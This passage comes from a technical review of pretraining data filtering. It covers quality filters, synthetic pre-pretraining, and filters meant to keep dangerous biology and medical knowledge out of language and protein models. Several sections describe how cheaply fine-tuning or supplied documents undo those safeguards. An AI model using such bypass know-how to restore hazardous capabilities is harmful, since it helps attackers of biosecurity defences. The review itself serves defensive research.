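| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All hand-written rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

As computation increased, the raw text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models needed fewer passes to get there. The billion-parameter model trained on raw text had the best result overall. The smallest model never did better on the raw text than on any of the four more loosely filtered versions, and its loss curves did not suggest that it would.

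DCLM's pipeline was at a clear disadvantage in this comparison, because a billion-parameter model can easily memorise 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM's filtered text, more than the hand-written rules had left. The raw pool and the looser filters still did better than DCLM's text.

The English filter alone discarded nearly three quarters of the tokens, many of them presumably ordinary text in other languages rather than junk. The gain may come partly from this text, if German or Spanish pages help a model with English once it has been trained on the English pages many times. That would be less surprising than a benefit from spam.

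### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues added real junk to the training data to see how much a model can absorb. One kind consisted of 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters, in random order. A small model did worse with this text in its training data, but the difference shrank as models grew. Adding random text equal to 20% of the pool even helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

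The other kind was real web pages with their words shuffled. Mohri and colleagues added as many as eight shuffled pages for every page in the original pool, which left only about a tenth of the documents in the largest mixture intact. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every mixture except the largest overtook the model trained on clean text alone after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" and "France" close together, so it carries some information. The shuffled pages also added new material, while the comparison model was trained repeatedly on the original pool.

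The one harm from the shuffled pages was that the model trained with them lost its advantage at predicting the first word of a document. At that point a model has no context for distinguishing a shuffled page from a normal one, but a few words are enough. Mohri and colleagues expect this problem to persist at any model size, though it matters little in ordinary use.

### Why extra capacity helps, and when it cannot

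Mohri and colleagues explain these results with a simple model, a table of numbers that converts inputs into predictions. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns it can hold. Suppose the training data mix several tasks, some useful and some junk, and each task needs one pattern. If the rank is at least the number of tasks, the best table predicts every task as well as the noise allows, and the junk does no harm. If the rank is lower, the best table holds only the patterns that reduce the total error most, so common junk can displace a rare but useful pattern.

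The proof requires that the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so that the table's input alone identifies the task. This requirement makes the result relevant to web text. The requirement holds for random letters, which look nothing like an encyclopedia entry, but it can fail for a false entry, which can look exactly like a true one. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so it does not explain why a real model needs many passes before the raw pool gives better results.

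Mohri and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of covariate and conditional shift. Strange inputs do little harm to a large enough model, while wrong continuations of ordinary inputs do. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough should learn it. For this case they derive a formula for what a filter gains. Let $p$ be the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer, and suppose the filter keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong text and $\beta$ of the right text. The loss on that question then falls by

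$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

If 90% of the text is right, a filter that keeps half of the right text and a tenth of the wrong text lowers the loss by 0.08. If 50% is right, the same filter lowers the loss by 0.51. A stricter filter that keeps 5% of the right text and a tenth of the wrong text raises the loss by 0.10 when 90% of the text is right.

To estimate $p$, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and had OpenAI's GPT5-mini judge whether the pages they found supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, 2.80 pages on average supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, no page contradicted it. If only these pages counted, $p$ would be 92% for medical genetics, and even a perfect filter could lower the loss by only 0.08. But they chose subjects with very rare keywords, and people who spread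 falsehoods online write more about vaccines and elections than about medical genetics. The check is therefore too narrow to show that false text is rare across the web.

### A prediction for the whole crawl

The pool that developers use is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample in these experiments, so Mohri and colleagues measured how pool size affects the crossing point, the amount of training at which raw text overtakes filtered text. They compared the raw text only with the version that had passed the hand-written rules. For a billion-parameter model, the raw text overtook the filtered text after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. The crossing point therefore rose from under a billion total training tokens to about 100 billion. A model with 80 million parameters had a crossing point on the smallest pool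 but none on the largest.

Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, once with the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 600 and once with the number of passes fixed at four. By both estimates, the unfiltered pool becomes the better choice at a training budget of about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

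The two estimates agree on total compute but describe very different training runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At $10^{30}$ operations, a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with 17 trillion parameters that makes about 42 passes over the pool. Four passes imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

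The prediction is also a long extrapolation, more than nine orders of magnitude above the roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations that the billion-parameter model took to reach the crossing on the largest pool. The fits are almost perfectly straight, but each rests on very few points because the study had only five model sizes. Some of those points were extrapolated from runs that ended before the raw text had caught up. The full crawl also contains far more duplicates than a small random sample, so a pass over it provides less new text than was assumed in the experiments.

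The main measure was the loss on three cleaner collections of text. Results on PIQA, ARC-Easy and a test of social reasoning showed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier. All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, unlike Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. None had midtraining on selected text or any training after pretraining, and Mohri and colleagues say these stages may need more careful data choices.

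The experiments support filtering at current budgets. They are consistent with Fang and colleagues' claim that a filter helps when computation is limited, and Mohri and colleagues say the same. The experiments add good evidence that the best filter gets looser as models grow, and weaker evidence that eventually it is best not to filter at all.

### Preparing a model for noisy text

Some noise will get past any filter, so a developer might also try to make the model less sensitive to it. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, added a short stage before pretraining in which the model learns to predict artificial sequences. The sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which produce one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier tokens. The networks' parameters were random, so the output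 was meaningless, but each token depended on earlier ones in a way a model could learn.

The extra stage used 65 million tokens. Guo and colleagues then trained on web text in which they had replaced some sequences with random tokens. When they replaced 15% of sequences, a billion-parameter model that had gone through the extra stage needed 49% fewer text tokens to match the final loss of one that had not. They also split real web text into cleaner and noisier halves and trained smaller models on each. The extra stage helped with both halves, and more with the noisier one.

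The structure of the sequences seems to matter more than the extra training. Random tokens gave no benefit, and the same amount of extra clean text gave very little. Sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples had almost no effect. Sequences from one or ten networks were not varied enough, and those from very large networks were apparently too hard to learn.

Guo and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Ordinary models learned to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. Models with the extra stage gradually stopped doing this, although the two groups did not differ in this way at the start of pretraining.

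The stage also lowered the loss when the text was clean, so part of the benefit is faster learning rather than resistance to noise. If both stages used the same batch size, the billion-parameter models trained on only about 3.3 billion tokens. The head start may matter less in a run of trillions. Guo and colleagues also kept the amount of training fixed, so each random sequence replaced a real one. Mohri and colleagues added junk and let training continue, which may be why the junk did so little harm in their experiments.

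### Harmful knowledge is not junk

Junk does little damage to a large model because the model can learn to recognise it and separate it from other text. But a model learns from a clear, accurate page on how to make a virus more transmissible as it would from any good science page, and its loss on scientific text may well improve. None of the tests in these experiments would give the model a worse score for learning that material.

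If a large model can learn from pages with their words in random order, as the findings on shuffled words suggest, it may also learn from the fragments of a dangerous protocol that survive a safety filter. None of these studies tested this on harmful text.

The main argument for loosening a quality filter, that it causes too much repetition, also hardly applies to a safety filter. The quality filters in these experiments removed between half and 98% of the text, while a safety filter may remove 1%, which causes almost no extra repetition at any budget. Safety filtering may even work better at larger scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that the effect of filtering on the targeted knowledge grows with computation, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a larger initial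 gap in larger models.

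## Removing documents that carry dangerous knowledge

A document-level safety filter scores each page for dangerous content and drops the whole page if the score passes a threshold. Such filters matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company that hosts a model can block suspicious questions and monitor accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's computer. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Removing them exposes less if the dangerous knowledge was never in the training data.

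In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without text on certain parts of biology, then trying to restore what was missing. Their stand-in for weapons knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by specialists about related but harmless facts. Knowledge of these facts is called proxy knowledge below.

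### A word list, then a classifier

The makers of WMDP also supplied the trusted set. It has 24,453 research papers that contain proxy knowledge, which serve as the forget set, and 66,360 papers on general biology, which serve as the retain set. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from these in two stages:

1. **Word list.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from the forget papers, then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The team kept a term only if forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks.
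2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT-Large, a small language model fine-tuned for this task, scores the flagged documents in chunks. The filter removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

The terms came from all 24,453 forget papers according to the paper's main text, but from only the 15,231 in the training split according to the appendix.

The word list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On held-out test documents, more than a third of which contained proxy knowledge, its recall was 98% and its precision was 44%. Its precision on the web is much lower, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier. Llama judged about 75,000 flagged web pages and, by the paper's counts, found proxy knowledge in only about 11% of them. If Llama was right, just under 1% of the pool contains such knowledge, and the word list alone removes about eight harmless pages for each page it should remove.

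The classifier learned from 198,184 documents:

| Source of the label | With proxy knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled collections from WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions of those documents | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Flagged web pages judged by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The data in the second and third rows is meant to reduce covariate shift. Nearly all the trusted documents were scientific papers, but on the web the same facts also appear in lectures, exams and news articles. So the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers in those three forms, and added real web pages labeled by Llama.

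The word list mainly saves computation. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and about half of that went into rewriting papers. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% as much as training. Running it on every document would have taken roughly 3%, assuming the unflagged documents are about as long. But the word list misses pages that explain a dangerous procedure in everyday words or in another language, so the classifier never runs on them. The 98% recall is weak evidence about such pages, because the test documents were mostly papers or close relatives of papers.

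### What the filtered models knew

The filtered models and the unfiltered one each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of DCLM's filtered text, and the last 50 billion formed a midtraining stage with extra scientific and instructional text.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

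| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop, since extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points each. The filtered models' remaining lead could come from surviving knowledge or from skill at eliminating wrong options, so they may not be fully ignorant of the dangerous material.

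General ability changed little. The average over four benchmarks was 56.1 without filtering, 55.5 with the word list alone, and 57.9 with the classifier added in midtraining. The last gain should not count as a benefit of filtering, because almost all of it came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores also rose 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training.

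O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget papers, replacing true facts with false ones, and mixed the results into midtraining. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the proxy tests. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

### Fine-tuning and open books

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forget papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because some of the exam questions came from those same papers. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit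 breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

The protection is weak in absolute terms. The attack used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that such an attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more. They expect getting the text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they say nobody knows how good an attacker's dataset would have to be.

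Filtering also does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions from abstracts of forget papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at this, but no model withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because a person who can search for the right passage could read it themselves. This is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for a system that searches hundreds of papers, picks out the relevant ones and combines them, since a person would need expertise to do that without the system.

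### A high score on synthetic documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six classifiers of several kinds:

- a small language model fine-tuned on harmful and harmless examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a constitution in its prompt
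- the holdout-loss comparison described earlier, with a reference model specialised in harmful text
- fastText
- a search for names that call for caution

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model trained only to be helpful. The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1 on this test, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94.

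Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model did the scanning. Used alone, it lowered the trained model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Measured against the 25% that guessing would score, a third of the model's advantage disappeared:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

The drop is too large to be noise, but the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The team found no significant loss in science, mathematics, code, prose or overall MMLU at the chosen threshold.

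Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that added the prompted Sonnet to the small model. The F1 scores suggested this would be the better filter, but models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than models trained without any filter. The increase may be noise, since an error of 0.4 points is large next to a lead of 8.7, but the filter clearly failed to lower the scores.

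Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, a problem called covariate shift. Every test document answered an exam question, and Sonnet judged documents it had written itself. A web page might mention a dangerous method in only two sentences out of fifty, or describe it in the jargon of a doctoral thesis. Sonnet's lead of 0.02 on the synthetic documents is no evidence that it would do better on such pages.

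There may also have been a conditional shift. An ordinary virology paper can contain the answer to a WMDP question without breaking any rule about weapons. If Sonnet applied the constitution correctly and kept that paper, the model would still learn the answer. The right label for the paper depends on whether the standard is the constitution or the exam, and better synthetic documents would not resolve that. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the result from the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with a conditional shift. That classifier learned from papers the exam questions were based on, and adding it to the word list kept many documents from being removed while exam scores stayed low.

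The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information the filter was meant to catch. This is evidence of the filter's precision but not of its recall.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) tested filtering on models that process proteins instead of text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and the models learn by predicting hidden letters. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and someone might misuse one to help design a pathogen.

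This filter needed no classifier, because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from. The broadest version removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrow version removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each.

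The filter raised the models' loss on viral proteins at every size but hardly changed it on other proteins. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, removing all viral sequences lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no significant change in smaller models. The drop grows with model size because larger models learn more from viral sequences. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gain was 0.23 with or without the filter.

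The filter's effect varied widely between families of viruses, which these averages don't show. Retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

Fine-tuning undid much of the protection. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences brought the largest model's loss on viral proteins back to the unfiltered level, using $47 to $79 of computing time. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model in mutation prediction. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some excluded knowledge.

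The researchers trained each model only once and did not test whether it could help someone do harm. They also stopped training earlier than the original developers of this model family did. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so a full-length run might have shown a larger effect.

### Why the verdicts differ

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, while the protein researchers say it isn't durable, even though reversing it costs under 100 dollars in both studies. Much of the disagreement comes from their different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other safeguards, most of which fail within a few hundred steps, while the protein researchers judge it by what an attacker would have to pay.

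Removed text is harder to find again than removed protein sequences. Most of the relevant sequences are public and already sorted by virus, whereas the relevant text is scattered through a vast literature and takes expertise to recognise. This advantage of filtering text could shrink if language models become good enough to do the sorting.

How well filtering works may also depend on the kind of knowledge being removed. Facts such as the result of a particular experiment are hard to deduce, so a language model has to encounter them somewhere. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so a filtered model could learn something about them from non-viral ones. Training on non-viral proteins did help models predict viral mutations, but to predict hidden letters, they depended heavily on sequences from the virus family in question.

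Better labels would not remove the weakness. The protein filter had the origin of nearly every sequence on record, far more than any text filter could realistically have, and fine-tuning still reversed the filtering. Larger models cost more to restore, so scale might help more, but if the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times as large as the biggest one tested would still cost only 5,000 to 8,000 dollars.

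Guerra doubts that anyone will build a fully tamper-resistant model. RAND therefore treats model safeguards as one layer among several, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to an attack.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers said in 2025 that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues list statements about Google's Gemma 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and several OpenAI models, including the open-weight gpt-oss. None of these statements gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, by what method or how it checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer used a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* or a short list of banned words.

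Anthropic is more open about its experiment's method, but Chen and colleagues describe the trained model only as medium-sized and don't present the filter as part of any released Claude model. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), safeguards at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include monitoring accounts and vetting users for access to advanced capabilities. Both apply to a finished model that the company hosts, so neither would protect one with open weights.

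Developers of biological models are more specific about what they exclude from training. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Because the excluded categories are public, other researchers can test whether the exclusion works.

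Developers still have no common standard for what to exclude. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who says that no expert-backed framework identifies which biological datasets pose meaningful risks. She and more than 100 other researchers want governments to restrict access to a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. Such a rule would also address the weakness that fine-tuning exposes, because a developer's filter does little if anyone can download the removed data and fine-tune the model on it.

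### The biology that goes too

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. A filter that removes this information therefore removes it for medical uses too. The developers of Evo 2 kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data, and researchers have since used the model to help design working ones. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, such viruses could treat infections that resist antibiotics.

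O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Their sample of midtraining documents that both stages had rejected included papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and a report on lung transplants. Some rejected pages had nothing to do with biology, such as an article on oil prices and another on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

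The classifier's threshold of 0.0105 explains many of these mistakes. A document could be removed if the classifier gave any part of it just over a 1% probability of being harmful. This threshold removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. The classifier therefore rated about three fifths of the removed documents as more likely harmless than harmful.

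The benchmarks may understate what the models lost. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, but left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with the filter's target. A model could therefore lack much of what a doctor needs to know about viruses and still score just as well on that test. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively hurt models most in chemistry and biology.

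A less strict filter might avoid most of this damage. O'Brien and colleagues released a model they had trained on data filtered through both stages, with the threshold at 0.5. This filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list alone removed. They left that model out of their main tests, so it's unclear how much of the protection depends on removing the other eight ninths.

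One proposal for hosted models is to give vetted users a separate database of dual-use knowledge, since a filtered model can still use information supplied to it. A vetted biologist could then get help that the general public could not. Developers can't control access this way once they release a model's weights, and users of that model lose whatever knowledge the filter removed.

Even an accurate document filter has to keep or discard each page whole. With the invented influenza review from earlier, it either leaves the few risky passages in the training data or removes the ordinary biology along with them.

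## Removing single tokens, and coping with missed labels

Most pages that contain medical text are about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, reports that about 23% of documents in FineWeb-Edu contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than a tenth medical, and the remaining 40% contain a little. A document filter has to set a cutoff somewhere in this range. The paper's filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so it discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical sentences in the documents below the cutoff.

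A model can learn something from such leftovers. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

### One medical sentence in a page about bees

Token filtering makes the decision separately for each token. Take this invented paragraph, and count each word as one token:

> My grandfather kept bees for forty years. After his heart attack he took warfarin, which slows clotting by blocking vitamin K. He stopped eating spinach but continued to keep bees.

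Suppose a classifier flags all 14 words of the second sentence. Rathi and Radford tested two ways to handle them. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but drops the flagged tokens from the training loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } t \text{ is flagged} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original words.

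| Treatment | Words in the input | Words the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the document | 29 | 29 |
| Drop the document | 0 | 0 |
| Loss masking | 29 | 15 |
| Removal | 15, plus 14 placeholders | 15 |

Loss masking and removal can give different results, as the word "spinach" shows. The grandfather gave up spinach because it is rich in vitamin K. Under loss masking, the model is still trained to predict "spinach" with "warfarin" and "vitamin K" in its context, so it can still learn that they are connected. Removal takes those terms out of the context, so the model can learn only that a beekeeper stopped eating spinach, but it also leaves gaps in the text.

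### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Models small enough for a research budget learn too little about weapons to test whether a filter works, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the nearest part of the retain domain. They had to draw the boundary by hand, and they included virology, neurology and human physiology in medicine but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

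They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and measured the loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other fields. To compare the two kinds of filter, they varied how strict each was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. When both filters reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less.

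The slowdown from filtering is the ratio of the computation used to train a filtered model to the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably not exact. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model in the series used roughly 1/900 of the computation of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than the smallest one in the series, so estimating it seems to require extending the curve below that model. But even a 900-fold slowdown would be 30 times the figure for document filtering.

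Measuring loss also favors a method that works by changing the loss, so Rathi and Radford tested the largest models on questions as well. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Token filtering made the answers about a tenth as likely to be correct according to the paper's main text, and as little as a twentieth as likely according to a figure caption. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media could all contribute. The model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

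### Refusals and fine-tuning

Removing medical knowledge from a chatbot achieves little if it then invents medical advice, so a developer would want the filtered model to decline medical questions. To test whether a model can recognise a subject it knows little about, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

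Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. A further test supports this. Classifiers built on the filtered models' internal representations could distinguish medicine from everything else about as well as classifiers built on an unfiltered model, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble getting the model to discuss one filtered subject and refuse another.

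Token removal was also the hardest to undo when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers. They compared it with RMU, which, like circuit breaking, scrambles how a finished model processes unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model's medical loss. The loss-masking model needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model needed 1.5 times as many.

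The filter was also about ten times less effective when it started only after 40% of training. Developers who filter only a late stage, such as midtraining, will probably get much weaker results than these.

### Labels for single words

People can label a few hundred documents, but labelling millions of separate words is much harder, so Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internals of an existing model.

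A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features, chosen from many thousands. Because so few are active at once, people can often say what a feature responds to, such as references to health. The labelling had four steps:

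1. **Find medical features.** The team took a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical descriptions. After the team dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. **Mark the obvious tokens.** A token counts as medical if at least two of those features are four standard deviations or more above their average activity. One feature would not be enough, because some general health features also respond to ordinary biochemistry.
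3. **Spread the labels.** A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active on it. The procedure repeats this until nothing changes. In "insert the catheter", the second step might mark only "catheter", and this step can then add the other two words.
4. **Train a cheaper classifier.** Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would cost too much, so the team labelled 128,000 documents, drew 8.2 million tokens from them, and trained a probe to predict the labels. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers.

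The probe needs context from both sides, since the word after "virus" may show whether the page is about influenza or computers. An ordinary language model uses only the text to the left. Rathi and Radford therefore trained pairs of small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and gave the probe the internal activations of both.

| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|---|
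| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small model that fills in hidden words | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of models | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, half trained on medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| Largest pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

Most of the gain came from the switch to pairs. The smallest pair beat ModernBERT-Large with less than a third of its parameters. The final version, which is slightly bigger than ModernBERT-Large, improves on the smallest pair by only 0.014.

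With every classifier set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, those with higher F1 scores were also better filters. But F1 scores cannot be compared between tasks. The document classifier reached 0.941 and was still the weaker filter, because correctly labelling a half-medical page as medical does not separate the medical text from the rest.

The 0.894 measures agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels. Rathi and Radford chose the cutoffs for those labels mostly by inspection and describe them as noisy in systematic ways. The labels also mark medical knowledge rather than text that improves medical ability. A passage on careful reasoning from incomplete evidence might help a model with diagnosis, but no medical feature would flag it.

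### How much wrong labels cost

To see how errors weaken a filter, Rathi and Radford took their best classifier and reversed each of its decisions with probability $r$. The classifier starts with an accuracy of $a = 0.89$, so the error rate becomes

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a) = 0.11 + 0.78\,r$$

Reversing a tenth of the decisions, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. The compute slowdown followed a power law, falling steeply with the first few extra errors and then levelling off once little protection remained.

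A small calculation makes the steep start less surprising. Suppose a filter misses 5% of medical tokens. If a tenth of its decisions are reversed, it misses $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$, so the model trains on almost three times as much medical text. If a fifth are reversed, it misses 23%, which is less than two thirds more than at a tenth.

A curator with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags more of everything. Suppose this cuts the share of medical tokens missed from 10% to 1% but raises the share of ordinary tokens lost from 3% to 20%. The model then trains on a tenth as much medical text as before and still sees 80% of the ordinary text, from which a large model can learn most ordinary subjects. In runs of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking, stricter filters moved models towards high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as the models grew.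 But at any given size, a stricter filter also made the model worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters if the developer has enough computation. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which varied the threshold of their best classifier. A bad classifier may give some dangerous passages scores so low that no usable threshold would catch them.

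In one separate experiment with worse labels, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token got the label of the sentence or document it was in. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse, although the gap between the resulting filters widened as models grew. Coarse labels are useful for subjects where no sparse autoencoder has suitable features.

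In another experiment, a probe on a pair of 13-million-parameter models labelled half of the training set, and a probe on the largest pair was trained on those labels. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the small one that supplied its labels, but the larger document classifier was consistently less accurate than its small counterpart.

The paper does not establish the reason, but the amount of data is a plausible one. Half of the training set contains about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents. The larger probe has about 1,800 weights, so there are about 2,300 labelled tokens per weight but only 36 labelled documents. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but the token classifier still has far more examples over which its teacher's random errors can cancel out.

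### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

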